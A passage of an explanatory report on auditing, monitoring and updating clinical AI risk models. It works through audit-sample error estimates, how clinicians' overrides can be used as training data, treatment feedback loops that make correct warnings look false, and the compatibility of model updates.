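The limited launch should begin on a few wards, with rules for stopping it agreed beforehand. If wards join in random order, as Mayo's care teams did, those still waiting can serve as a comparison group. Less is known about the monitoring that follows. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

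### Signs of unread acceptance

*Learning from Disagreement* describes a hypothetical clinician who accepts 95% of a system's recommendations without evaluating them. Her record looks like agreement but contains almost no information about whether the recommendations are good. The paper suggests monitoring each clinician's "acceptance entropy". If this means the usual entropy of a yes-or-no answer, it depends only on the acceptance rate, so a clinician who accepts 95% scores 0.29 bits whether she reads every recommendation or none.

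An override rate has the same weakness, because few overrides can also mean that the model is good. Other patterns in the record are more informative, although each can have an innocent explanation:

| Pattern | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The clinician accepts predictions within seconds of opening them | She has just examined the patients |
| She accepts 20 in a row at the end of a shift | She made her judgements on the ward round and entered them later |
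| She accepts scores with missing inputs as often as complete ones | The screen doesn't make the missing inputs obvious |
| She accepts as many predictions as usual while a data fault distorts the scores | The fault barely affected her patients |

The last pattern is the most informative, because a data fault tests clinicians' review in the same way as deliberately planted errors. If a laboratory changes a code and the model stops receiving its results for a month, the hospital can later check whether clinicians overrode the model more often for the affected patients. If they didn't, they either weren't checking or couldn't see the fault on the screen. In either case, the hospital should examine the design before blaming anyone.

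### The audit sample

To find out how many errors get through, the hospital needs an audit sample, a random set of predictions that auditors must review whatever the clinician did with them. Suppose the hospital draws 200 of 5,000 predictions and the auditors judge 20 of them wrong. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 14%. If clinicians voluntarily corrected only 50 of the 5,000, counting their corrections would give an error rate of 1%, but the audit estimate would still be 10%.

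The log is misleading because clinicians correct only the predictions they doubt. Evaluations of diagnostic tests have long had a similar problem, called verification bias. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a test whose result influences which patients have a biopsy. Patients with a reassuring result may never have a biopsy, so nobody discovers the test's mistakes about them.

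Like other late reviewers, auditors should see only the data available at the time, and not the clinician's response. They can judge fairly directly whether a patient had sepsis. For a predicted 30% risk of death, they can check the inputs and judge whether the score was defensible. The hospital separately checks whether about 30 in 100 such patients die.

The same 200 cases also show how often clinicians catch the model's errors. If they had corrected 5 of the 20 wrong predictions before the audit, they caught about 25% of the errors in live use, far below the 80% in the simulation. With only 20 errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, but even 49% would mean that the simulation overstated how many errors clinicians catch in live use.

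A hospital may want to audit some kinds of prediction more heavily than others. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 predictions flagged a patient and 4,500 did not, and that the auditors review 100 from each group:

| Group | Predictions | Audited | Chance of selection | Judged wrong | Each stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 100 | 1 in 5 | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 4,500 | 100 | 1 in 45 | 4 | 45 | 180 |

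Simply dividing 64 errors by 200 audits would give 32%, which is far too high because the audit contains so many flagged patients. The weighted estimate corrects this:

error rate = (sum of 1 ÷ chance of selection, for each audited prediction judged wrong) ÷ total predictions

The estimated error rate here is (300 + 180) ÷ 5,000, or 9.6%. Every prediction must have some chance of selection, and the hospital must know that chance. The estimate is also sensitive to rare findings, since one more error among the unflagged patients would add 45 to the estimated total.

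Auditors make mistakes as well. Let d be the share of errors they catch and f the share of correct predictions they wrongly reject. The earlier formula for working back from an override rate also corrects an audit:

true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

If the observed error rate is 10% and the auditors catch 80% of errors (d) and wrongly reject 2% of correct predictions (f), the corrected estimate is about 10.3%, because their two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. If they caught only 60% of errors, it would be 13.8%. If they caught 80% but wrongly rejected 5% of correct predictions, it would be 6.7%. The auditors should take the planted-error test themselves, since the ward clinicians' d and f may be quite different from theirs.

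The correction also makes the estimate less precise. With d at 80% and f at 2%, a margin of error of 4 percentage points becomes about 5, even if the hospital knows d and f exactly. The correction matters most when errors are rare. If auditors reject 2% of the predictions for unflagged patients, and they wrongly reject 2% of correct predictions, the audit provides no evidence that the model missed anyone.

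### Corrections as training data

Once a hospital knows how reliable its corrections are, it can consider training the model on them. The developer first has to decide what a correction should change. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes feedback on particular cases from general feedback about how a model should behave. Developers can use either kind to change the training data, the penalty the model minimises during training, or the model's parameters. For example, if a clinician reports that a lactate result was recorded for the wrong patient, the developer would correct that patient's data. If the clinician reports that the model gives lactate too much weight, the developer might limit how much lactate can affect any score.

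*Learning from Disagreement*, a 2026 paper by Prabhjot Singh and colleagues at the company Altitude, divides overrides into five kinds, each with its own remedy. Most of its examples concern SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that reduce hospital admissions for heart failure:

| Kind of override | Why the clinician overrides | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | She knows something the record doesn't contain | The patient says he isn't taking his tablets | Add the missing information to the model's inputs |
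| Judgement | She has the same information and disagrees | She rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is high | Change how the model values the recommendation |
| Workflow | She agrees but can't act now | There is no time to counsel the patient at this visit | Leave the override out of the training data |
| Protocol | A local rule takes precedence | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Tell the model about the rule |
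| Capability | She lacks the skill or confidence to act | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers the patient | Offer support and leave the recommendation in place |

Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the system has to infer the kind of override from the action they took instead, their past behaviour, their colleagues' responses and any reason they gave. A short list of reasons would help separate overrides due to workflow from those due to judgement, but few people will select "I don't know how to do this".

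Capability overrides can cause what the paper calls suppression bias, in which a system stops giving sound advice because clinicians cannot carry it out. Suppose 50 clinicians receive a correct recommendation to start the drug, and 35 override it because they have never prescribed it. A system that counts every response equally learns to treat the recommendation as bad and stops making it. Patients then miss a useful treatment, and clinicians no longer see a prompt that might have led them to learn how to prescribe it.

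The proposed remedy gives more weight to clinicians whom the system considers capable:

weight = a + b × capability

Everyone receives a base weight of a, plus extra weight for skill equal to b times their capability, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the 35 who override have a capability of 0.2 and the 15 who accept have 0.9. With a = 0.1 and b = 1, the overrides have a total weight of 10.5 and the acceptances 15, so the system keeps the advice. With a = 0.5 and the same b, the totals are 24.5 and 21, so the system suppresses it. In this example, the system keeps the advice only if b is more than about three times a, so the remedy depends on the developer choosing a and b well.

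Estimating capability is also partly circular. The system rates clinicians by how well their decisions match its current model's estimate of the best decision, then uses the ratings to update the model. A doctor who is right when the model is wrong may therefore receive less weight. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose checking the finished model against patient outcomes. They also warn that if the most capable clinicians share a bias, giving them extra weight will amplify it.

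The framework has not yet been validated. It grew out of work on a single platform, and the paper says that tests of its predictions are under way. The company also stands to benefit if overrides are seen as valuable data. The examples concern treatment recommendations, but a risk score can be correct even when the user can't act on it. If a doctor dismisses a mortality alert because she finds conversations about dying difficult, the hospital should offer training rather than change the score.

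A direct test is to train one copy of the model with the corrections and another without them, run both silently, and compare them on audit cases that neither has seen. Only corrections entered within the correction window should count, since late ones may reflect the outcome. Even timely corrections can be wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions, 18 of the 78 overrides were wrong when clinicians reviewed every prediction, so nearly a quarter of the corrections would have been false training labels.

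### When a correct warning looks false

Training the model on patient outcomes may not be safer than training it on clinicians' opinions. A correct warning can prompt a treatment that prevents the predicted outcome, which makes the warning look like a false alarm.

Suppose 100 similar patients each have a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment, and treatment halves the risk. The model predicts 40% and flags them all, and staff treat 80. Of those, 16 deteriorate, as do 8 of the 20 whom nobody treats. With 24 events among 100 patients, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. The developer retrains it on these results, and it now predicts 24%, which is below the hospital's threshold of 25%:

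| Version of the model | Predicted risk | What staff do | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | Treat 80 of the 100 | 24 |
| After one retraining | 24% | Treat nobody | 40 |
| After two retrainings | 40% | Treat 80 of the 100 | 24 |

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) analyse this process mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. In their model, repeated retraining can leave predictions swinging between two values, as in the table, if staff respond sharply to changes in the score, but predictions settle if the response is mild enough. For example, if treatment increases with the score so that the remaining risk is 40% × (1 − score), the predictions run 40%, 24%, 30.4%, 27.8% and so on, approaching 28.6%.

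Once a score has settled, it correctly predicts what happens when staff respond to it. But it no longer gives the patient's risk without treatment, which a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to treat. Liley and colleagues also show that the settled score generally doesn't lead to the fewest bad outcomes for the effort available. Their analysis assumes, among other things, that staff always respond to a given score in the same way and that developers use only the latest data. They point out that these problems arise even under such idealised conditions.

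Successful treatment distorts the evaluation of overrides too. When doctors confirm a sepsis warning and treat the patient successfully, the warning looks false, while a warning they dismiss is more likely to come true. Comparing outcomes after confirmed and dismissed warnings can therefore make good doctors look worse than they are.

Liley and colleagues discuss three remedies:

- Developers can model the treatment as well as the risk. They then need to know who received what and when, and must account for the reasons why staff treated some patients and not others.
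- The hospital can keep a random hold-out group for whom it calculates no score. Their outcomes show the risk without the model's influence, but these patients lose any benefit from it.
- The hospital can specify exactly what staff should do at each score and adjust those instructions instead of the model. This may bring the system under medical device rules.

Clinicians do not see the model's predictions during the silent trial, so it provides a hold-out group without taking a working tool away from anyone. Its data are therefore worth keeping, although they become less useful as patients and treatments change.

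The same feedback makes monitoring harder. Feng and colleagues simulated a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, where those at high risk get a follow-up appointment. If the appointments prevent readmissions, the model's observed positive predictive value falls below its true value. They compared six procedures for detecting a real decline in performance, based on three measures and on either ordinary records or randomised appointments. They also tried a simple procedure that ignored the effect of the appointments. It was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes among the slowest.

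The most sensitive of the procedures that accounted for treatment checked whether predictions were too extreme for any group of patients. Its result is harder to interpret than a change in positive predictive value, and an alarm may concern only a very small group. In the simulations, randomising the appointments sped up detection when the decline affected predictions for patients who had an appointment, but slowed it when the decline affected predictions for those who did not.

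Another approach is to monitor only untreated patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) show in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that this can work if the monitoring compares patients with the same predicted risk and one of two conditions holds. Either the recorded data must account for the treatment decisions, or any hidden difference between treated and untreated patients must stay constant over time. A hospital can't fully verify the first condition from its records, and the second could fail if doctors begin to distrust the model.

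Too much trust in a model, or automation bias, can also hide its failure from both its users and the people monitoring it. In one simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than with less trusting clinicians, because hardly any of those patients remained untreated.

### Updates that move the errors

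Patients, treatments and laboratory codes change, so most models eventually need updating. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that keeps the original model and continually adjusts its output. A mathematical guarantee limits how much worse the average prediction error can become than if the hospital had left the model alone. The method can also combine the original model with a newer one. In a test on past records of 108,002 admissions, it combined a model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease with a second, regularly retrained model. The average AUC was about 0.925, compared with 0.904 for the original model alone. But the guarantee concerns how well predictions fit the recorded outcomes. If treatment has changed those outcomes, a better fit doesn't necessarily mean a better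 estimate of the risk without treatment.

An update can also improve a model and still make its users worse at correcting it. Suppose the old version is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients. Clinicians have learned where it tends to fail and catch 60 of the errors, which leaves 40. The new version is wrong about only 70 patients, but the old version was right about 50 of them. Clinicians still catch 60% of the 20 familiar errors but only 20% of the 50 new ones. They miss 8 familiar errors and 40 new ones, so 48 errors remain, compared with 40 under the old version.

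*Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) describes ways to measure this kind of disruption. One existing measure, backwards trust compatibility, is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the example, it is 850 of 900, or 94%. The measure depends on the threshold, so it doesn't suit a hospital that ranks patients instead of dividing them into high and low risk.

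Ötles and colleagues therefore count pairs, each made up of one patient who had the outcome and one who didn't. Their measure is the share of pairs that the new model ranks correctly, among those that the old model ranked correctly. A better AUC doesn't guarantee a high share. If the AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.85, the lowest possible compatibility is

(0.80 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ 0.80 = 81%

so the new model could reverse nearly a fifth of the pairs that the old one had ranked correctly.

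They also trained new models to preserve correct rankings and predict accurately. For models predicting death in hospital from intensive care records, this raised compatibility by 0.019 (plausible range 0.005 to 0.035) without a significant loss of AUC. The gain is small, and no clinicians used the models, so it is unknown whether they would have noticed the difference or made better corrections.

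Before releasing an update, a hospital can run both versions silently on the same patients and list the kinds of cases that only the new version gets wrong. It should include these in the announcement to clinicians and in the next set of planted errors. The audit should also count errors separately for each version, because clinicians may not catch the same share of errors in the new version as they did in the old one.
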